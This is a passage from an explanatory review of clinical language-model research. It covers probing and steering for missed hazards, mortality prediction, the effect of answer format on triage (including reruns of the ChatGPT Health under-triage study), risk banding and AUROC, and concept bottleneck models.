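| Qwen: activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

For Steerling, changing random scores fixed more hazards than changing the relevant ones, and both changes broke more answers than they fixed. More than 99.9% of the scores were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues suspect most information bypasses the scores on its way to the answer. The original answers were also generated with random sampling, so some would probably have changed on a second run anyway.

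The autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed nothing, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also be the problem, because it was trained on only 62,662 tokens and left about 1,455 features active for each one, when the method is supposed to activate only a few. One would also expect a result of exactly zero if the change had never taken effect.

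Steering along the separator vector worked best, with a net gain of 15 hazards. At a strength of 1, it fixed five and broke five, while a random direction fixed seven and broke seven. At a strength of 5, it gained ten while a random direction lost six, so the direction seems to matter when steering is strong. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at a strength of 10.

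The gain of 15 may be an overestimate. The researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it may work less well on new ones. The published counts also cover only hazards. A change that makes the model more likely to report a hazard in every case would fix some missed hazards, but it would also cause false alarms in some of the 256 harmless cases, and the counts don't include those.

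Basu and colleagues suggest that steering several layers at once might work better. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B on all 1,273 medical exam questions in the MedQA test set. Probes could predict the model's failures slightly better than chance. The researchers then steered along the probe's direction, along differences between averages, and along combinations of up to five directions, at up to five layers at once. This fixed steering did not correct the failures. Tayebi Arasteh had no more success in changing the certainty that models expressed about medical claims, as the evidence-grade direction had a larger effect than a random one in only three of six models.

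*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that steering can also work in another setting, where it flips a model's decision about whether to call an external tool. But correcting decisions is harder than flipping them, because a correction has to change the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. In the study of disease categories described earlier, researchers raised the probability of correct answers by adding the direction for the correct category, but they already knew which category was correct, and clinicians using the model would not.

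If a clinic steered the model only when a probe detected a hazard, it would already have the useful information from the probe and could send the message to a nurse instead.

### Predicting death after cancer treatment

Zhan and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they measured the probe and the answer in the same way, on the same patients. As the previous section explained, both are weighted sums of almost the same numbers. The researchers also worded the question in two ways. In the original, they asked only for POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. In a fuller version, they explained what each word meant and listed factors to consider, such as symptoms and response to treatment.

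| Method, using Qwen3-8B | AUROC | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | Patients predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, original wording | 0.828 | 47% | 69% |
| Answer, fuller wording | 0.858 | 75% | 36% |
| Probe | 0.868 | 80% | 30% |

About 16% of the patients died within 90 days, but with the original wording the model predicted far more deaths, and its accuracy was 47%. Comparing that accuracy with the probe's AUROC of 0.868 would give a misleading gap of 40 points, because the two measures are different. When both are measured by AUROC, the probe leads by 4 points with the original wording and by 1 point with the fuller wording. Rewriting the question therefore improved the ranking of patients by about 3 points, and training a probe on 8,126 labelled records added about 1 more.

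The low accuracy came mainly from the cut-off. The model's probabilities put patients in roughly the right order but were too high overall. A reader can't see this ordering in the printed word, but can recover it from the output probabilities alone. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because predicting that every patient would survive would have been right for 84% of them.

The probe's small advantage also depended on having enough labels. In a preliminary test, the probe's AUROC was 0.836 with 100 labelled records, 0.845 with 500 and 0.860 with 4,470. The model's answer had an AUROC of 0.846 without using any labels, so a hospital with a few hundred labelled records would have gained nothing from a probe. Using a larger model is another option. The answers of Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.871, slightly higher than that of the probe on the smaller model.

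The answer did lose more information in one condition, when the researchers put the notes and outcomes of five similar patients before the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.795 in the preliminary test, while a new probe, trained on the hidden representations that the longer prompt produced, still reached 0.845. The model's answers had shifted towards the number of deaths among the five examples and away from the patient's own note, but the hidden representations still held most of the predictive information. The comparison is imperfect because the representations also reflected the outcomes of the similar patients, which have some predictive value.

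This is better evidence that an answer left information out than either of the larger gaps, because the probe and the answer used the same text and measure, and the researchers know what changed. Simply removing the examples also improved the answer's ranking of patients.

Discharge summaries may keep the gap small because they often make the outlook clear, for example by recording that a patient went to a hospice. When Zhan and colleagues excluded those patients, the answer's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.840, and the probe's remained about 0.01 higher. The gap could still be larger for notes that leave more to inference.

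### Five-point and ten-point ratings outside medicine

The studies so far mostly concern categories or yes-or-no questions. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied non-clinical ratings. They had models judge the quality of written responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

The printed ratings lost a lot of detail. In one test, 12 models rated both responses in pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher rating in 50% of pairs and the same rating in about 43%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to about 27%. The ratings were also unstable when the models sampled their answers. Even the steadiest models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

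Girrbach and colleagues compared these printed ratings with the expected score and with a probe trained to separate better responses from worse ones, both of which avoid most ties. The table shows how often each method chose the better of two responses, averaged over ten test sets, and how well its scores correlated with reference ratings from people or GPT-4. The researchers broke ties between printed ratings at random.

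| Model and method | Better response chosen | Correlation with reference ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, printed rating (1 to 10) | 74% | 0.59 |
| Phi-4, expected score | 80% | 0.59 |
| Phi-4, probe | 80% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B, printed rating (1 to 10) | 74% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 14B, expected score | 64% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 14B, probe | 78% | 0.48 |

For Phi-4, the expected score improved on the printed ratings as much as the probe did, and it required no training. For Qwen3 14B, the expected score did badly, and only the probe improved on the printed ratings. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Part of the cause may be the two-digit score problem described earlier. Qwen models split "10" into "1" and "0", so an excellent response can look like a very poor one. A scale that stops at 9 would avoid this problem.

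The probes were less useful for reproducing the ratings, because they had learned only which of two responses was better and their training tended to push scores towards the extremes. They also did not consistently beat the printed ratings; Phi-4's probe did better on six of the ten test sets and worse on the other four. Such a probe might help a clinic decide which of two patients to see first, but a clinic that needs a score with a fixed meaning, such as a 4 on the CGI-S, would need to train the probe on that scale.

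### What "the model knows more than it says" can mean

The phrase covers several situations that call for different remedies. In the evidence-grade study, a simple classifier could extract the information from the words of the claim, so saying that the model knew the grade adds little.

In the cancer study, the output probabilities held most of the information that the printed word left out. Recording those probabilities and choosing a sensible cut-off would recover it. Only the remaining difference, about 0.01 in AUROC without examples and 0.05 with them, required access to the hidden representations.

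In the strongest sense, holding the information means that the model computes the correct clinical judgement but doesn't use it in its answer. A probe alone can't establish this, because it may combine information that the model never combines. Successful steering would be better evidence, but the best attempt for hazards left 60 of the 79 missed cases uncorrected. This doesn't prove that the model lacked the judgement, because the steering may have been too crude, but it leaves the claim with little support.

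Outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models, but a clinician can compare a model's written reasoning with its decision and sometimes find a gap. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) made this comparison for cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. Not all of these cases are failures to act on knowledge, because a model may mention a step only to reject it. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, partly because it committed to an action more readily, and that action was often wrong.

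### A warning from outside the model

Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review. This is a more modest aim than correction, and it avoids the main difficulty with steering because a warning can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. The warnings must still be right often enough to justify the time nurses spend reviewing them.

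On the published figures, the monitor looks much better than steering. An accuracy of 96% on 400 cases means 15 errors. Even if all 15 were hazards that the model also missed, the probe would still have flagged 64 of the 79 hazards that the model's answers missed under the original scoring, while the best steering method fixed 19.

But 70 of those 79 were vignettes written by the physician. A program that flagged every vignette and no real messages would therefore catch 70 of the 79, although it would also flag all 68 harmless vignettes. The probe made far fewer errors overall than such a program would, so it is certainly the better monitor on this mixture, but it is much less certain to be useful in a clinic, where every message is real.

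Hazards were also rarer in the real messages (6%) than in the study's cases (36%). Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 60 contain hazards, and a monitor catches 90% of the hazards while wrongly flagging 10% of the other messages. The monitor would flag 54 hazards and 94 harmless messages, so nearly two in three warnings would be false. A clinic might accept that many false warnings to avoid missing an overdose, but it would need to know the figure before relying on the monitor.

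The evidence-grade study shows why a monitor also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes to flag claims with weak evidence (graded low or very low). The probes had a median AUROC of 0.692 and a median accuracy of 71%. Flagging every claim would have been 73% accurate, because 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims had weak evidence. The probes could still help a reviewer decide which claims to check first, but Tayebi Arasteh notes that a simple text classifier does about as well. Such a classifier also works with commercial models, whose hidden representations a hospital can't see.

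A probe is therefore more promising as a warning than as a way to correct answers, but it has to outperform a text classifier and the model's own probabilities on the clinic's own messages. The most important cases are the real hazards that the answers miss. The study by Basu and colleagues had nine of these under the original scoring, and the published results don't show how many the probe would have flagged.

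## Does forcing a choice among fixed levels change the model's judgement?

When a model answers "C" on a four-level triage scale, a clinician will normally assume that it would have given the same advice in its own words. That assumption is wrong if there is a format effect, meaning that the required answer format changes the model's judgement of the same clinical text. Much of the clinical evidence on format effects comes from one test of a health chatbot and the attempts to repeat it.

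In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes the method. The team wrote 60 cases across 21 medical specialties, and three physicians determined the correct urgency of each. The team ran every case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke. In one asthma case, though, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting.

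The prompt required ChatGPT Health to write an explanation of at most 150 words, choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and state its confidence as a percentage. The model had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the test with other models to find out how much of the error rate came from these instructions.

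### What the 51.6% counts

The figure rests on only four of the 60 cases, the ones for which D is the sole correct answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In each pair, one version includes measurements and the other gives only symptoms and history. ChatGPT Health answered each case under 16 conditions and chose a less urgent letter in 33 of the 64 answers.

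Of those 33 answers, 28 came from the 32 asthma conversations and only 5 from the 32 about ketoacidosis. The asthma label is also open to dispute. The patient in the symptoms-only version can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and a physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the only defensible choice.

The 16 conditions can also change a model's recommendation. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four cases in their basic versions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. The answer format was the same throughout, so the answer letters do not explain this large change in judgement. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants.

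### The asthma experiment

For their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had language models write 17 new cases under a physician's direction. Five models answered them in two ways. In one, the models received the original restrictions and had to choose a letter. In the other, they received only a patient's message and replied freely, and two language-model judges converted each reply into a letter. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

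That difference of about 6 points can't be attributed to the letters alone, because the free-text arm also dropped the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the ban on questions and the instruction to use only the message. To isolate the effect of the answer format, the researchers kept the text of the asthma case fixed and ran each model 25 times per format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

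| Model | Forced letter | Free text | All the original restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In a smaller test on asthma and ketoacidosis, adding the other restrictions one at a time made much less difference. The asthma experiment is the clearest evidence that the form of an answer can reverse a triage decision, though neither Claude model was affected. The researchers chose the case that had caused most of the under-triage, so the result can't show how common such reversals are.

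### The same question on the original cases

In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on all 60 original cases, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. They had a model rewrite each case as a message a patient might send, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the range the original physicians accepted.

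| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, forcing the model to answer with a letter raised accuracy by 5.7 points with the patient's wording, but made almost no difference to overall accuracy with the original wording.

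Some comparisons in this table mix several changes. The top and bottom rows differ in both wording and answer format. The two letter rows differ in wording, but the original prompt also asked for an explanation and a confidence figure, while the letter-only prompt forbade any explanation. Even the two patient-message rows differ in scoring. Software read the letters, but judges had to interpret the prose, and they disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the answers.

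The accuracy figures also need a baseline. The accepted range is C or D for 24 cases, C alone for 10, and B or C for 4. A program that always answered C would send nobody to the emergency department and still be right on 38 of the 60 cases, or 63%.

### Advice that depends on the next message

In free text, the models under-triaged the four emergencies 50% of the time, close to the original headline figure. The judges scored every one of those answers as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies were more urgent than that suggests. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them.

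The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation in each free-text reply and ignore contingency plans, so they often chose C. When the models that wrote those replies had to answer the same message with a letter, all 12 answers were D. A physician who reviewed two of the free-text replies to the emergency cases also read them as C, but considered C appropriate and the advice safe.

Under the written advice, a patient with no glucose meter would go to the emergency department, which matches the letter D, but a patient with a normal reading would not. A clinician would want to know about this condition, and neither D nor the judges' C conveys it. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimated that 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and that 37% asked the patient a question, although none of the formats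 let the patient reply.

Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about the correct answer. The physician looked again at 15 contested replies and agreed with at least one judge about what each reply recommended. But the physician's preferred level fell within the accepted range for only six.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. Each format produced a new answer, so the design can't separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how it was scored. In the title of an earlier version of their paper, they attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability". They changed this to "not only model capability" in the current title, and they no longer claim that letting models answer naturally generally restores their performance.

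The instructions given with a fixed set of levels can affect a model's answers as much as the restriction to those levels. In a single run, the researchers asked models to reason as a frontline clinician, separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care, and then choose one of four levels with a rationale. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, compared with 86.7% when it gave only a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%, a larger change than any model showed on the patient messages between answering with a letter and answering in free text.

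### Three open models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to three models whose hidden representations they could read, to find out where in the computation the formats diverge. The patient's message was identical in both formats, but the multiple-choice version added the four options and an instruction to reply with one letter.

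| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Multiple choice, letters reassigned | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |

Free text helped the smaller Gemma model and hurt the larger one. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031 for each), but the difference for Qwen could be (p = 0.45).

A model might do badly on multiple choice because it tends to pick a particular letter. To test this, the researchers reassigned the letters in all 23 other possible ways, so that "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" might be A, B or D instead of C. The models repeated their original letter only 21% to 23% of the time, no more than the 25% expected by chance, but repeated their original care recommendation 64% to 83% of the time, so their choices depended mostly on the content of the options.

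The original layout still mattered for Gemma 4B. Reassigning the letters raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8% on average, nearly its free-text score. The problem seems to come from how this model's preferences combine with the usual order of letters. A hospital that tested only one layout could easily miss it. Reassigning the letters didn't raise Gemma 12B's accuracy and barely changed Qwen's.

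Most disagreements between the formats were small. On 14 cases, Gemma 4B was right in free text but wrong in multiple choice, and its letter was always one level less urgent than its written advice. In 13 of these, it chose B, a visit within a few weeks, while its written advice was C. On six cases, Gemma 12B was right in multiple choice but wrong in free text, and the two answers differed by one level in five of them. Qwen's results were less reassuring because on three cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, it chose A, monitoring at home, while its written advice was C.

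Gemma 4B's improvement also has little to do with emergencies. In both formats, it missed all four cases where D was the only correct answer, and it chose emergency care in 2 of the 1,380 runs with reassigned letters. Always answering C would score 63%, so switching answers from B to C can greatly raise this model's accuracy without making it better at recognising emergencies.

### Answers that four letters cannot express

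Some written answers matched none of the lettered options. When one patient described symptoms of high blood pressure without giving a reading, Gemma 12B advised going to the emergency department if the reading was above 180/120, visiting a clinic the same or next day if the upper number was between 140 and 180, and seeing a doctor within one to two weeks if it was lower. These are three different levels of urgency, and the choice between them depended on a reading the patient could give in the next message.

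When the judges could use a fifth label, "deferred", for such answers, both applied it to four of Gemma 12B's replies, two of Qwen's and none of Gemma 4B's. A physician considered three of Gemma 12B's four deferrals clinically appropriate. The deferral rate was much lower than the 60% found in the commercial models, but the definitions differ. The keyword search counted any conditional advice, while the judges counted only answers that did not commit to a level.

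Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that deferral doesn't explain why Gemma 12B did worse in free text, because all four deferred answers had counted as correct under the four-letter scoring. Their case-by-case results don't quite support this, since they list the blood-pressure answer as B when only C or D was acceptable. One case would change little, but the larger problem is that a four-level scale has no option for "it depends on the reading".

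### Where the urgency becomes harder to read

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether a case's accepted range included emergency care, as it did in 28 of the 60 cases. The probes used sparse autoencoder features from a late layer of each model. One set used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the patient's story, and another used the features active at the decision token. The table gives their AUROCs.

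| Position and format | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's story, multiple choice | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Patient's story, free text | 0.962 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Decision token, multiple choice | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |
| Decision token, free text | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.485 |

Urgency was easy to read from the story and harder to read at the decision token, although this difference was not statistically clear for Gemma 4B. The researchers see this as consistent with format affecting the model when it selects an answer rather than when it processes the case.

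The near-identical results for the story only weakly support that idea. The answer options came after the story, and a token's hidden representation depends only on the text up to that point, so the two formats had to match there. At the decision token, the fall was about as large in free text as in multiple choice, so the fall alone can't explain why the two formats gave different answers.

The almost perfect scores for the story may also be too high. The researchers trained each probe on 59 cases and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every case. But each case with measurements has a twin without them, with the same accepted range. The training cases nearly always included the test case's twin, so the probe could score well partly by recognising the story.

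At Qwen's decision token, the probe's AUROC was 0.525, which is close to guessing, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. The probe's failure doesn't show that the information was absent. It may have been in the part of the hidden representation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct (an error of about 34%), or it may have reached the decision token in a later layer.

Other measurements do point to a difference at the decision token. Three features that responded to medical text in each model were active during the story but inactive at that token. In the Gemma models, features whose activity peaked on the multiple-choice instructions supplied over 91% of the measured direct contribution to the scores for the four letters. For Gemma 12B, a tool that translates hidden representations into sentences described the story as medical and the decision token mainly as a quiz requiring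 one letter, with medical content in the background.

These findings are correlations, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They do not claim that the features they found cause the format effect, that the models use the urgency their probes detected, or that the rest of the clinical representation is the same in both formats. When they removed three format-related features from Gemma 4B, or steered it away from the multiple-choice direction, at most two of its 60 answers changed. This resembles the failed attempts to correct hazard triage described earlier. The researchers plan to swap hidden representations between matching decision tokens to test causation more directly. They don't recommend free text as the safer format, since models still missed emergencies when using it.

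### Options that give the answer away

Results from medical exams can greatly overstate how much fixed choices help in triage. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% when they chose a diagnosis from a list and 57.0% when they had to name it themselves. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that hiding the options lowered twelve models' scores on medical questions by roughly 24 to 40 points.

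A list of diagnoses contains the right one, so a model can recognise an answer it would not have thought of. A triage scale offers the same four levels for every patient, so it gives no such hint about the case. *From Small to Large* similarly leaves out a test whose answers are always yes, no or maybe, because hiding those choices doesn't make a question open-ended. The large losses on exams are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a model stops using a severity scale.

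A model's familiarity with an answer format may also matter. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance changed more when models moved from multiple choice to a ranked list than when they moved to an open answer. The paper attributes this to models seeing many multiple-choice questions in training and few ranked lists. A clinical scale with an unusual layout could cause similar problems.

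The range of numbers on a scale can affect a rating. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate the same 150 non-clinical items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Overall, the models agreed with people most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. In a larger comparison of the models alone, ratings were fairly consistent across scales for tasks with clear criteria, but much less consistent for the quality of open-ended writing.

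Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the shorter range wasn't coarser. The models' ratings changed with the range, so a clinic can't assume that doubling a model's 0-to-5 rating produces the rating the model would have given out of 10.

### What coarse levels lose

A fixed scale can also lose information without changing the model's judgement. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists. The model and the specialists predicted which patients with bleeding from a burst aneurysm would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a later loss of blood supply to the brain. The main analysis covered 201 patients, of whom 60 developed it.

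The model gave its risk estimate as a whole percentage, while the specialists chose one of four bands: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75% or 76–100%. This gave the model an advantage, because it could rank two patients whom a specialist had to place in the same band. The researchers therefore sorted the model's percentages into the same four bands.

| Information available | Model's AUROC, percentages | Model's AUROC, four bands |
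|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.688 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.724 |

Ay and colleagues decided in advance to call the model non-inferior if the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC stayed above −0.10. With percentages, the model met this standard against both specialists at every stage. With four bands, it narrowly missed the standard on day 1, when the intervals extended down to −0.109 for one specialist and −0.105 for the other. Against one specialist the whole interval was below zero, so the model did worse than that specialist at the same resolution.

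The drop came entirely from sorting the model's existing answers into bands. The model might have chosen different bands if asked for them directly. The specialists' AUROCs might also have been higher if they, like the model, had given percentages.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose a model estimates the risk of a complication for six patients, three of whom later develop it.

| Patient | Complication? | Estimated risk | Two levels | Three levels |
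|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | High | High |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | High | Middle |
| C | Yes | 0.35 | Low | Middle |
| D | No | 0.50 | High | Middle |
| E | No | 0.30 | Low | Low |
| F | No | 0.10 | Low | Low |
| **AUROC** | | **0.889** | **0.667** | **0.889** |

Pairing each patient who had the complication with each one who did not makes nine pairs. The model's estimated risks rank eight of them correctly and wrongly put D above C, so the AUROC is 8/9 = 0.889.

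The two-level version counts risks of 0.5 or more as high. Four pairs are still in the right order, and D is still above C. The other four pairs are now ties, which count as half each:

(4 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 6/9 = 0.667

As *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* explains, scores with enough resolution have essentially no ties, but sorting them into categories afterwards can create them.

The three-level version has cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.66, which put patients B, C and D in the middle level. The model loses half a point because it no longer ranks B above D, but gains half a point because its mistake with C and D has become a tie. The AUROC therefore stays at 0.889, even though the correct distinction between B and D is lost.

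That result depends on the cut-offs as well as the number of levels. Raising the lower cut-off from 0.33 to 0.40 would put C in the bottom level and reduce the AUROC to 0.722. In the two-level version, counting a risk of exactly 0.5 as low would raise the AUROC from 0.667 to 0.833. A hospital that wants three levels should therefore test its own cut-offs instead of relying on another study's three-level scale.

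With only two levels, a clinic that has stored "high" or "low" also can't choose a more cautious threshold later. The yes-or-no answers in the hazard study had this limitation, but the probe's scores did not. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes a similar problem in medical studies that try to find the best cut-off for a score from a curve with only one cut-off on it.

A finer rating scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's most probable scores for two written answers tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%. The output probabilities contained some information about which of the tied answers was better. Among the nine-point ties, choosing the answer with the higher expected score, averaged over those probabilities, earned 72% of the available credit for GPT-4o and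 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for leaving them as ties.

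## How much accuracy is lost when a prediction must pass through named scores?

A stated score doesn't show how the model reached it, but a concept bottleneck makes part of the calculation visible by splitting it into two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the information about the patient, such as a note or a scan. The first stage, g, turns it into a short list of named scores, c. The second stage, f, calculates the prediction, y, from those scores and nothing else. The scores are therefore a faithful explanation of the second stage, although g may be a neural network that nobody can follow. Training usually penalises errors in both the prediction and the scores:

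total error = error in y + λ × error in c

A larger λ makes accurate scores more important.

The design also lets a clinician change the prediction by correcting a score. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), fluid fills both lungs for reasons other than heart failure. Suppose the second stage uses three yes-or-no scores, with weights invented for this example:

P(ARDS) = σ(−2 + 1.5 × pneumonia + 2 × shadows on both lungs − 2.5 × heart failure)

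| | Pneumonia | Shadows on both lungs | Heart failure | Sum | Probability of ARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 27% |

The first stage missed the patient's heart failure. When a doctor finds it on a heart scan and changes the heart failure score from 0 to 1, the probability of ARDS falls from 82% to 27%. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in a real patient. The bottleneck missed the patient's ARDS because a language model had wrongly recorded a cardiac arrest, and correcting that score produced the right diagnosis.

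### The first bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models identified arthritis by first predicting features that radiologists look for on an X-ray, such as a narrowed joint space. They showed that users could correct these features to update the final prediction. Training the first stage this way requires examples labelled for every feature.

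*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) avoided that labelling by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes. A radiologist wrote the questions for chest X-ray reports, such as whether the outline of the heart was normal. Each score was the renormalised probability of "yes", and a logistic regression made the prediction from the scores.

These scores predicted readmission and death in hospital about as well as the diagnosis codes in the patients' records. They did worse than both a fine-tuned language model that read the text directly and a linear model with 30,000 word-based features. The comparison on X-ray reports gave those two models an advantage, because software had generated the labels from the wording of the same reports.

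### Predicting a clinician's judgement

Later studies report losses ranging from zero to about 0.25 in AUROC. Much of the variation depends on the number of training cases, whether the scores cover what determines the target, and the strength of the comparison model.

Coverage is easiest to achieve when the target is a rating built from the same scores. A bottleneck that scored every MADRS item correctly would lose nothing on the total. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, tested a similar case with a veterinary scale that grades pain in sheep from their ears, eyes and nose. Their bottleneck produces eight scores for the states of these regions, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye, and uses them to predict no, moderate or severe pain.

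The researchers divided 484 photographs into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The bottleneck model's kappa averaged 0.524 (standard deviation 0.077 across the five parts), while an unrestricted image model averaged 0.609 (standard deviation 0.046). The loss of 0.085 is about one standard deviation of the bottleneck model's results, and the researchers don't claim that any single difference between their models is significant.

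A likely cause of the loss is the shortage of examples, since only 24 photographs showed severe pain. Missing information in the scale can't explain it. The reference grade for each photograph was the highest pain level among its rated regions, so correct region scores would always give the correct grade.

Narain and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. They used the records of 1,953 intensive care patients whom clinicians had labelled as having ARDS or not. Their first bottleneck turned 21 measurements and earlier diagnoses into 14 scores, mostly for organ failure, and was right for 69% of patients. They then had Llama 3 answer eight yes-or-no questions from the patients' notes and added the answers as extra scores, which raised accuracy to 79%. An ordinary neural network given the same measurements and answers also reached 79%, so the improvement came from the notes rather than the bottleneck.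 An older language model that read the notes and measurements directly reached 78%.

One of the eight questions asked for an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is very close to the target. That question can't account for the whole gain, because the pneumonia question alone raised accuracy to 76%. The notes also included discharge summaries, which often state the final diagnosis, so the result applies to finding past cases of ARDS, not to diagnosing a patient who has just become ill.

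*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) reports the largest loss. Sved and Lu predicted 50 common diagnosis codes for 113,918 hospital admissions. With a strict bottleneck of 160 named concepts, such as fever, insulin and gout, the mean AUROC across the codes was 0.699, compared with 0.947 for the best unrestricted model. They attribute the loss to reducing a long document to 160 numbers.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Some concepts, such as gout and asthma, are almost the names of codes, so accurate scores should predict those codes well. The researchers trained the strict bottleneck only once, using the same optimiser and loss as for their own model, which has a quite different design, and those settings may not have suited the bottleneck. A simple classifier trained on the concept labels would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the concepts and how much to the training.

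### Keeping the scores but loosening the bottleneck

Sved and Lu's own system recovers the lost accuracy, with an average AUROC of 0.942. It makes the diagnosis from 768 unnamed numbers. A separate part of the model produces the 160 concept scores that a clinician sees, so correcting one of those scores can't change the diagnosis.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also tested a looser design, which compared each region of the sheep's face with written descriptions from the pain scale but could still use the image directly. Its kappa was 0.578, higher than the strict bottleneck's. But the descriptions had almost no effect on the model's prediction, even though its charts seemed to show which ones mattered. Removing an entire description changed the raw score by only about 0.0001.

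Both designs save accuracy by giving up the guarantee that the named scores produced the answer.

### Predicting a later outcome

Even perfect scores may not fully predict a later event, because it may depend on things that no clinical scale records, such as how a hospital manages its beds. Named scores can still outperform hidden representations when there are too few cases to train a predictor on thousands of unnamed numbers.

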